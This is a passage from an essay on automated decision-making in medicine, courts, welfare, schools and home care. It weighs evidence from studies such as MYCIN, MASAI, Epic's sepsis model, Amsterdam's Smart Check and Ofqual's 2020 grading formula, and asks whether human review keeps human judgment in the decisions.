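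One of the three objections that Engin and colleagues answer is that if people write the rules, decisions under those rules are already human decisions. They reply that the core consists of cases that the rules couldn't anticipate. But only one of their four criteria concerns such cases. A fine for late payment, for example, is coercive, but a legislature can specify the exact amount in advance. The objection still stands for decisions like this, and a legislator who voted for the rule can answer for it.

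Another objection is that a second AI system could oversee the first. Engin and colleagues reply that this only adds another system that can't bear responsibility. They are right if no person makes the final decision. But their reply doesn't apply if the second system finds suspicious cases for an official to decide, and they support that kind of help elsewhere in the paper.

The objection they consider strongest, which Cary Coglianese has made, is that good programs can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept all of this, but reply that these advantages improve what the system does without settling who answers for it. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that somebody must answer for each decision, not that this person must be present when it is made. Their own model of accountability before automation is a minister who was personally responsible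 for every decision made under her authority, though she was absent for most of them. They could reply that an official was present, but the official's presence isn't what made the minister answerable.

The argument for having a person present is stronger when it rests on the details of a particular decision. An assessor who meets Mrs Alder and can grant the hours is able to respond to the gas before anything goes wrong, and can later explain why she did or didn't. A director who answers for 10,000 automated results can explain the policy, but not what anyone noticed in Mrs Alder's kitchen.

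Engin and colleagues extend the core to failures that appear only across many decisions, such as a formula that cuts care hours for thousands of women because they have daughters. Each woman can contest her own result, but no single case shows how much unpaid care the agency has shifted onto families. In addition to people making individual decisions, Engin and colleagues call for continuous monitoring by an institution that can correct these failures. An agency could start now, since it needs only its own records and someone with the authority to change the formula.

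The boundary of the core is much less settled. Engin and colleagues leave others to draw it in each field, including welfare. Mrs Alder's agency could plausibly argue that allocating 7 hours of care is an ordinary administrative decision because it can revise the figure next month, but her daughter could reply that a gas explosion is irreversible.

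## Do computers decide better than professionals?

The better a computer would decide alone, the more is lost by keeping a person in charge of the decision. Meehl and Dawes found that formulas usually predict at least as well as professionals, but a hospital, court or school also needs to know what happens to people once its staff start using a program. Medicine has the best evidence on this, because hospitals are used to running trials and doctors often learn later what was wrong with a patient.

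### Abdominal pain and meningitis in the 1970s

At Leeds in England, Timothy de Dombal and colleagues built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. It used records of earlier patients to give each disease a score:

P(disease) × P(symptom 1 | disease) × P(symptom 2 | disease) × …

P(disease) is the share of all such patients who have the disease, and P(symptom | disease) is the share of people with the disease who have the symptom. Suppose that 25 percent of patients have appendicitis and 50 percent have pain that will pass by itself. Pain moves to the lower right in 60 percent of patients with appendicitis and 10 percent of those with passing pain. Loss of appetite occurs in 80 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. A patient with both symptoms scores 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12 for appendicitis and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02 for passing pain, so appendicitis is six times as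 likely as passing pain.

*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal et al., 1972) compared a diagnostic program with doctors on 304 patients as they came into the hospital. The program diagnosed 91.8 percent of them correctly, compared with 79.6 percent for the most senior doctor to see each patient. But doctors had examined the patients and supplied the symptoms, so the study showed only that the program was better at combining them into a diagnosis.

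A 1986 study covered 16,737 patients at eight centers before and after the introduction of a computer diagnosis program. The accuracy of doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6 to 65.3 percent, and the share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent. The doctors had also started using a standard form for symptoms and getting feedback on their diagnoses, so the program may not account for all of the improvement.

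In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN, Stanford's antibiotics program, on ten cases of meningitis. They collected ten treatments for each case, including MYCIN's, those of five Stanford specialists and the one the patient had received. Eight outside specialists rated the treatments without knowing where they came from. They rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65 percent of the time, and each Stanford specialist's between 42.5 and 62.5 percent of the time. MYCIN received 52 favorable ratings out of 80 and the best Stanford specialist received 50, a difference too small to prove that MYCIN was better. The raters also had to rely on their own opinions, because nobody could know how patients would have done on treatments they never received.

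MYCIN never entered routine use. A doctor would have had to spend about half an hour at a terminal, typing in facts already in the patient's chart, to get advice on a few kinds of infection. The program ran on a research computer with no connection to the hospital's records.

### Cancer screening

The strongest current evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with help from an AI program that marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

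*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses, reports that radiologists using an AI program to read mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading by two radiologists. Their reading workload fell by 44 percent. The program could still have done harm if it had led radiologists to miss cancers that were then diagnosed before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it.

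The researchers had set out to check that the rate with the program was no more than 20 percent higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the program passed. The interval includes 1, though, so the trial does not establish that the program reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases", for which the better evidence is the rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches:

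sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With the program, sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, the extra cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity to 78.4 percent, about two-thirds of the improvement. Some of those extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, a problem doctors call overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

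The results are still good for screening, because the radiologists did less work without raising more false alarms. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test what would happen if the computer decided alone. A trial of a program for diabetic eye disease came closer to testing this. Among 900 people with diabetes, the program caught 87.2 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it, with no specialist checking its results. These rates met targets the researchers had set in advance, but they don't show that the program is better than eye doctors.

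Programs also help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In one trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients when a program marked suspicious spots during the examination, and in 40.4 percent without it. Most of the additional growths were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

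### Language models with real patients

Far fewer studies have tested language models on real patients. One of the largest, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool built on an OpenAI model at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI staff were among the researchers. The tool read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, depending on how serious a problem it found. Independent doctors who rated a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

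The study found no reliable difference in how patients said they felt afterward. The raters also saw only the written records, so a clinician who wrote fuller notes because the software prompted her to may have looked more careful than she was. The tool probably helped, but its effect on patients' health is less certain than its effect on their records.

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), Brodeur and colleagues compared an OpenAI model with two experienced doctors, using the records of fewer than 80 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. From the notes staff had written when each patient arrived, the model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about two-thirds of cases, and the doctors did so in roughly half. Neither the model nor these doctors met the patients, so the study did not test the skill of noticing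 at the bedside what belongs in the record.

Sánchez found only one randomized trial of a language model in open-ended diagnosis, and it used written cases instead of patients. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76 percent, and doctors without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92 percent by itself. Newer models are more capable, but a hospital that buys one can't assume its doctors will diagnose as well as the model does.

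### Epic's sepsis model

A program can also do much worse in hospitals than its seller claims, as Epic's first sepsis model did. In an independent test at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, it gave alerts for 18 percent of all patients but missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and reports an AUC of 0.65, well below the range Epic had claimed. Results varied widely between hospitals, and the AUCs listed in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

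Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found in 2024 that the program's measured accuracy depended on when they took the scores. The AUC was about 0.87 when they used scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. Much of the program's apparent accuracy therefore came from data that doctors produce when they already suspect sepsis, and studies that don't account for timing can overstate how much the program adds to the doctors' own judgment.

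Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 from 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, which is a real improvement. It also reports many alerts, most of them false. A program can rank patients well and still give mostly false alerts when few patients develop the condition. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The program catches 16 of them but also gives an alert for a tenth of the other 980, so nurses receive 114 alerts, 98 of them false. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how much the 16 patients gain from earlier treatment and what the nurses would otherwise have been doing.

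### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

A hospital usually learns which of its patients had sepsis. But when a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether he would have come to court if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the outcomes, or labels, exist only for people whom judges selected for release.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a model to New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. New York law required judges to consider whether the defendant would return to court, and the model predicted this from the defendant's age, charges and criminal record. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear.

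The judges may have decided better than this suggests, because the defendants they jailed may have been riskier in ways missing from the records. For example, a judge might have jailed a man because the man swore in court that he would never come back. The behavior of released men of the same age with the same charges would then be a poor guide to what he would have done if released.

Kleinberg and his co-authors partly got around this by comparing judges with one another. Judges in the same courthouse saw similar defendants, but some were more lenient. Suppose that Judge Lane jails 10 of her 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 she releases miss court. Judge Stone jails 20 of his 100, and 15 of the 80 he releases miss court. The researchers would have the model choose 10 more people to jail from Judge Lane's 90. They would know whether those 10 missed court, because she had released them. If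 6 of the 10 did, jailing them would have left 80 people free, 12 of whom missed court. That is 3 fewer than Judge Stone's 15, with the same number in jail.

The comparison is fair to Judge Stone only if the two judges had similar defendants. It also doesn't test the model alone, because Judge Lane picked the first 10 people to jail.

By the study's best-known estimates, using the model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing missed court dates. These estimates assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, which nobody could observe. They also come from simulations. No judge used the model, and judges who receive such scores can overrule them. The study gives good evidence that judges released some very risky people,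 but less certain evidence of how much a court would gain from using the model.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare office also had incomplete records, because it had looked closely only at the applicants it chose to investigate. In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check, a scoring model that would replace caseworkers in deciding which benefit applications to investigate. Investigators can ask for bank statements or visit applicants at home, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a higher share of cases.

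Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the care the city took in building Smart Check, a model that flags welfare applications for review. The data scientists trained it on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to particular facts. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which wanted the city to drop the project. According to Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it and a third would make the decision.

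The city then had to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
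| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but it was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch applicant. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data, and 47 percent of the Dutch, had applications that investigators considered worth investigating. When two groups differ like this, a model that makes mistakes can't treat them equally by every measure. Some of the difference may have come from how caseworkers judged the applications, since the city admitted that their labels were partly subjective.

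The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. It retrained the model, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had problems and more weight to those whose applications did not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, this almost removed the difference between the two groups, and the model seemed about 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

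In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at identifying applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to the training data, in which investigators had found more than half of the applications worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people on benefits. A higher cut-off would have reduced the flags, but nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias. The city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project in November 2023.

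A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced them, in which case nobody could compare the two on the same people. Smart Check's accuracy relative to caseworkers is therefore still in dispute, but after spending around €500,000, the city could not show that the model was better or that it didn't discriminate.

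Amsterdam stopped the pilot and went back to its caseworkers, although its own test had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Stopping was reasonable because the city had promised applicants a fairer system and could not show that it had one, but it has never held its caseworkers to the standard it applied to the program.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Smart Check did not predict well enough to be useful. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicted well, but the state still struggled to show that it had helped anyone. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department used the system to score students in grades 6 to 9, using more than 40 facts about each one, and label them as having a low, moderate or high risk of dropping out.

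*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly ten years of data and found that it accurately sorted students by their risk of dropping out. To test whether the labels helped students, the researchers compared those whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. These students were almost alike except for the label, so a clear difference in graduation rates would have been an effect of the label. The system might have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reported their early findings more bluntly, as no effect on students labeled high risk.

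One likely reason is that labeling students high-risk doesn't by itself help them learn. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state never gave schools guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Without those records, researchers can't tell whether the extra help failed or schools never provided any. Teachers and principals told The Markup that they had little training in how the system made its predictions, and students found the high-risk label discouraging.

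Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that schools needed individual scores. A Wisconsin student's chance of graduating depends so heavily on the school and district that the state could identify schools with high dropout rates and help everyone there. They argue that this would direct help about as efficiently as the scores, even if the scores are accurate and the help works. It would also avoid labeling individual students.

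### Choosing what to measure

Researchers could check the abdominal pain program against a final diagnosis, and the Wisconsin system against a list of graduates. Bail decisions are harder to check because the outcome, though clearly defined, is missing for everyone in jail. Smart Check's designers had only investigators' opinions about which applications deserved a closer look. Those opinions were a proxy, or stand-in, for what the city wanted to know.

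In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied ImpactPro, the program that used patients' predicted costs as a proxy for their needs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who checked only that would have approved it. But at the score where the hospital automatically enrolled patients for extra care, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8, because hospitals and doctors had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

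The researchers then fitted new models to the same patients' records. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top-ranked 3 percent when a model predicted costs, and 26.7 percent when a model predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

Mrs Alder's agency would have to make a similar choice before testing its formula against its assessors. It could measure how often each matched the hours that officials used to grant, how many clients went into the hospital, or how much the agency spent. A formula that left more of the work to Mrs Alder's daughter would do well on spending, and might also keep Mrs Alder out of the hospital for as long as her daughter could manage.

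## What formulas left out: exam grades, teacher ratings and home care

Mrs Alder's agency could measure the right thing and still use a formula that left out the gas. In England, Texas, Arkansas and Idaho, people protested or sued after public bodies used formulas to grade pupils, rate teachers and allocate care. They objected mostly to what the formulas left out. Some of the formulas also contained mistakes, but those are a different problem because an agency can correct them and keep the formula.

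### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of COVID-19. Pupils still needed grades, especially the 18-year-olds whose university places depended on their A levels. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, asked teachers to give the grade each pupil would most likely have received in each subject, and to rank the pupils.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* explains why it did not simply award the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A levels with an A*, the top grade, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools had also been more generous than others, so pupils at the stricter schools would have lost out.

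Ofqual therefore kept the rankings but, except in small classes, replaced the teachers' grades with a prediction for the whole class:

*P* = (1 − *r*)*C* + *r*(*C* + *q* − *p*)

Exam boards calculated this separately for each grade. Every term except *r* is a percentage of pupils who get that grade or higher.

- *P* is the predicted percentage for this year's class.
- *C* is the percentage at the same school in recent years, which for A levels meant the previous three.
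- *q* is the percentage of this year's class who would get the grade if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar earlier exam results.
- *p* is the same prediction for the school's pupils in the earlier years.
- *r* is the proportion of pupils whose earlier exam results the boards could find, either in this year's class or in the past ones, whichever proportion was lower.

The difference *q* − *p* shows whether this year's class is stronger than the earlier ones. Suppose 20 percent of a school's past pupils got at least an A in history, *q* is 30 percent, *p* is 25 percent and *r* is 0.8. Then *P* is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (20 + 30 − 25), or 24 percent. In a class of 25, the first six pupils in the teacher's ranking therefore get an A or A*. The boards then adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could change the grade of a pupil close to a boundary.

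A pupil's own earlier results affected the prediction for her class but did not decide her grade. If nobody at her school had recently received an A* in the subject, and her class was no stronger than the earlier ones, the formula predicted no A* for anyone, even if she was the best pupil the school had ever had. In Ofqual's worked example, the formula provisionally failed the pupil ranked last in a class of 35 because 4 of the school's 89 past pupils had failed.

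Before the results came out, Ofqual told schools it was withholding the model's precise details because some schools might otherwise try to work out their results early. Schools could have tried this because calculating the results didn't require anyone to look at pupils' work once teachers had submitted their rankings.

Ofqual made an exception for small classes, where a few unusual pupils can distort the figures. It combined the number of pupils in this year's class, *n*, with the number in the past years, *m*, in a kind of average called the harmonic mean:

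*H* = 2 / (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

Pupils received their teachers' grades if *H* was below 5 and the formula's grades if it was above 15. Between those values, the boards blended the two. A class of 8 at a school with 24 past pupils had an *H* of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30 percent.

The statistical reason for this was sound, but pupils in small classes gained because teachers' grades were generally higher. Ofqual foresaw this and could have kept the national results level by marking down the larger classes, but thought that would be worse for the pupils in them. Small classes are more common at private schools, where the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

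When pupils received their A-level results on 13 August, about 39 percent of the grades were lower than the ones their teachers had submitted. By Ofqual's count, 96.4 percent were within one grade of the teacher's, but a drop of one grade could still leave an applicant short of the A their university had asked for. Ofqual had also tested the formula on the 2019 results, looking at schools with at least ten pupils in a subject. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90 percent of pupils. But Ofqual assumed in this test that the rankings were correct, so the test showed that it could predict how many pupils in a class would get each grade, but not whether the right pupils would get them.

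The formula limited grade inflation as Ofqual had intended, and the share of A levels graded A or above rose by only 2.4 percentage points. Four days later, after protests, the government and Ofqual dropped it. Pupils got the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. That raised the share graded A or above to about 38 percent, compared with about 25 percent in 2019. The share rose again in 2021, when teachers set the grades from the start, and did not return close to its 2019 level until 2023. Ofqual had been right that teachers' grades would cause inflation, and that pupils with strict teachers would lose out because they had no generous grade to fall back on.

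A better formula could have fixed part of this, for example by comparing each pupil with her own earlier results and sending surprising cases to an examiner. That would have helped the brilliant pupil at the weak school. But no formula could have determined how she would have done in an exam she never sat, because the evidence didn't exist. She needed some kind of test, or teachers who graded to a common standard, with outsiders checking samples of their pupils' work. Ofqual says it had no opportunity that summer to guide teachers toward a common standard.

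### Houston's teacher ratings

Unlike England, Houston's school district had test results, and from 2011 to 2015 it used them to rate its teachers with EVAAS, software made by the company SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardized tests with the average progress in Texas, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the difference is. Teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest of five ratings.

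The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the consequences of these ratings. For two years, the ratings made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in three successive years between 20 and 25 percent of those teachers left. An expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between results of −2.01 and −1.99, though they received different ratings.

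A teacher with a low score could not check it. SAS treated its program as a trade secret and did not show it to the district, which passed the scores on without auditing them. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than teachers did. When the district found a mistake in one teacher's score, it would not correct it. It told teachers that it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores too. The judge, Stephen Smith, called this a "house-of-cards fragility". If each score depends on all the others, a teacher can't know that hers is right without the data behind every score.

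Smith considered this a due-process problem because most of the teachers had a contractual right to their jobs. Before a public employer takes away such a job, it must explain why in enough detail for the teacher to point out any error. He relied on an earlier case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over a drug test after their urine samples had been destroyed. The controllers won because they could not have the samples retested. Smith thought the teachers were in a worse position because scientists agree on how to detect cocaine in urine but not on how to measure good teaching. SAS could keep its secrets, but then the district could not fire teachers based on them.

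This decision let the teachers' claim go forward, but the case never reached a trial. The district had dropped the software in 2016. It settled in October 2017 and agreed to restrict its use of such scores, according to AFT, a national teachers' union.

The court rejected the teachers' challenge to the quality of the ratings. They argued that class size and type biased EVAAS, and that a teacher's score fluctuated from year to year. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS*, they also complained that the tests did not match what they taught. Smith ruled that even if all the criticisms were true, the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were related to a teacher's effect on test results. The ruling therefore protects teachers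 from miscalculated scores, but not from scores that are calculated correctly and miss most of what they do well.

Publishing the formula would have ended the secrecy, but it would not by itself have let a teacher check her score, because any rating that compares teachers depends on data about other teachers' students. The district could have released those data without names or paid an independent auditor. Better tests would also have captured more of her work, but no formula could have given her credit for work that nobody recorded, such as talking a student out of leaving school. To credit that work, the district would have needed someone who knew her classroom. The district did send supervisors to rate lessons, but the teachers said it pressed the supervisors to match their ratings to the software's scores, which the district denied. If the teachers were right, the supervisors' ratings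 added very little.

### Home care in Arkansas

In Arkansas, nurses used to visit disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, and decide how much help they should have with washing, dressing and eating. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead, in a program that served about 8,800 people, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Judge* (2018). Nurses still asked the questions, but the software used some of the answers to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours of help.

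Seven people with severe physical disabilities sued, saying the change had cut their care hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of the state supreme court's 2017 ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that one assessor had recorded no foot problems for a person because that person's foot had been amputated. He also reported that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few.

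A better formula would have fixed the mistake about cerebral palsy, and a better question the one about feet, but somebody had to notice the mistakes first. A nurse who set the hours herself would have seen at once that a missing foot is a problem, much as Dreyfus's bettor saw that a jockey's grief could affect the race.

The courts never ruled on what the formula should count. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using it because the public notice before its adoption had been inadequate. The Arkansas Department of Human Services itself reports that the notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change. The department responded with an emergency rule, which a legislative committee approved the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The department then kept using the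 formula. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned his finding five to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The majority thought the department had adopted the formula properly, as it had been told to do.

The state could not simply go back to the nurses' judgment either. In an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, CMS, which oversees Medicaid, said it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". CMS was right to want consistency, but the state could have asked to keep the formula and let nurses override it when the result made no sense.

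### Home care budgets in Idaho

Idaho gave adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home, and its software worked much like the formula in Mrs Alder's case. An assessor visited, talked to the person and a relative or guardian, filled in a six-page form by hand and typed the answers into a computer. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a woman identified as K.C. Her budget started at $24,476.75, fell by $3,190.68 because of her age, rose by $8,881.87 because of where she lived, and was adjusted in the same way for other answers on the form. According to Courthouse News, the plaintiffs complained that the state had cut the starting sum from $54,965.

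At first they couldn't find out why their budgets had fallen. The state called the reasons trade secrets, according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented them. Once the court made the state explain, they learned that the department had planned to build the formula from 3,512 people's records but could use only 733. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Others had identity numbers that matched nobody or lacked the answers from the assessment, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The remaining records underrepresented one region of the state.

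The department replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. Judge Lynn Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found. The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 percent of people too little. Officials had once been able to reconsider budgets, and they had raised 62 percent of those they reviewed. People with low budgets had the most reason to ask for a review, so that figure can't be applied to all budgets. But the state had then abolished this form of review, and it had never checked how many people's budgets were too small.

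The only option left was an appeal, which was hard to win. A manager could raise a budget only if a person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that no law or regulation defined, and did not have to explain a refusal. Part of the calculation came from a booklet in which the assessor scored skills such as copying a circle, then added up the points and copied them over by hand. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but nobody could use the booklet at a hearing because a publisher owned the copyright. Most of the people affected could not have prepared an appeal alone, and the state did not pay anyone to help them.

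Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violates due process. He wrote that he was not asking for perfection, but he gave the state 90 days to produce plans to improve the formula and test it regularly, to define "health and safety", to let people use the booklet in an appeal, and to make sure each recipient had a suitable person to help.

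A better formula, which the court ordered, would have fixed much of the problem. It still wouldn't have covered everyone, because the people in the lawsuit had conditions ranging from severe epilepsy to Down syndrome, often several at once, and the few hundred records used to build a formula can't have included most of the combinations. That is why three of the four plans concern the appeal. Winmill also refused to rule that Idaho must ignore its budget. How much the state should spend on care is a political question, and a more accurate formula would only divide whatever sum the state had chosen.

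Getting a better formula has also taken a very long time. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* describes a later settlement that included clearer notices, a written "health and safety" standard and copies of the booklet. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court appointed a special master in 2024, eight years after the ruling, to speed things up. A special master is an outside expert who helps carry out a judgment.

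### Machine-scored essays

Ofqual's formula never used pupils' work, but programs that score essays do. Texas has used one in its state tests since December 2023. The program learns from about 3,000 answers that people have already scored. At the start, the state expected people to look at about a quarter of the answers, including those the program scored with low confidence.

Researchers usually judge essay-grading programs by how often they agree with human markers. Tamara Tate and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested ChatGPT on about 1,800 school essays in 2024. In one large batch, scored from one to six, it came within a point of the human score 89 percent of the time. It matched the human score exactly about 40 percent of the time, while two trained people matched each other about half the time. Newer models may do better.

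Agreement within a point is easy to achieve, though. Suppose markers score 1,000 essays from 1 to 5, giving 100 a 1, 200 a 2, 400 a 3, 200 a 4 and 100 a 5. A program that gave every essay a 3 would be within a point 80 percent of the time. Exact agreement is harder to fake, but a program can also reach it by copying the markers' bad habits, such as rewarding length and tidy paragraphs.

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students wrote a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical but meaningless essays. A commercial scoring program gave one of the essays 5.4 out of 6. A current language model would probably identify that essay as nonsense, so a better program does seem to fix the problem in this case.

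In 2025, a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, read her students' state test essays and thought the scores looked wrong. The state's testing company found that its software had misscored about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays, and rescored them. People had been rereading about a tenth of the machine-scored essays as a check, but the teacher's complaint exposed the problem. This was a more ordinary fault, which the company could fix without changing the intended scoring criteria.

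A good scoring program may well be more consistent than a large group of hurried markers, and for practice essays that may be enough. But Ofqual told exam boards in 2024 that they must not use AI as the only marker for exams that decide a pupil's future. Neither a program nor a human marker who has never met a pupil can tell from an essay alone that she normally writes well but was ill that morning.

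## Does human review keep human judgment in the decision?

In Massachusetts, routine human review did not expose the fault in the essay-scoring software. Most laws on automated decisions rely on the same safeguard.

Human review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. In an invented example, a program produces 1,000 outputs, and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 but also reverses 19 of the 950 that were right, so the agency makes only one more correct decision than the program would have made alone.

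In general, review increases the number of correct decisions if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects and *s* is the share of right outputs that she spoils. Here the two sides are 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.020 and 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. For yes-or-no decisions, this means that more than half of her overrides must be right. If a better program gets only 10 outputs wrong and the reviewer keeps her habits, she will correct 4 and spoil about 20.

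The formula counts all mistakes equally, though they may not be equally bad. If wrongly refusing care is ten times as bad as wrongly granting it, a reviewer who turns refusals into approvals does more good than harm even if only one in ten of her overrides is right.

### What the laws assume about reviewers

Legislators have mostly assumed that reviewers can find the mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and official documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven, including the EU's draft AI Act, call for "meaningful" oversight. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and that most of the evidence suggests people can't oversee algorithms reliably.

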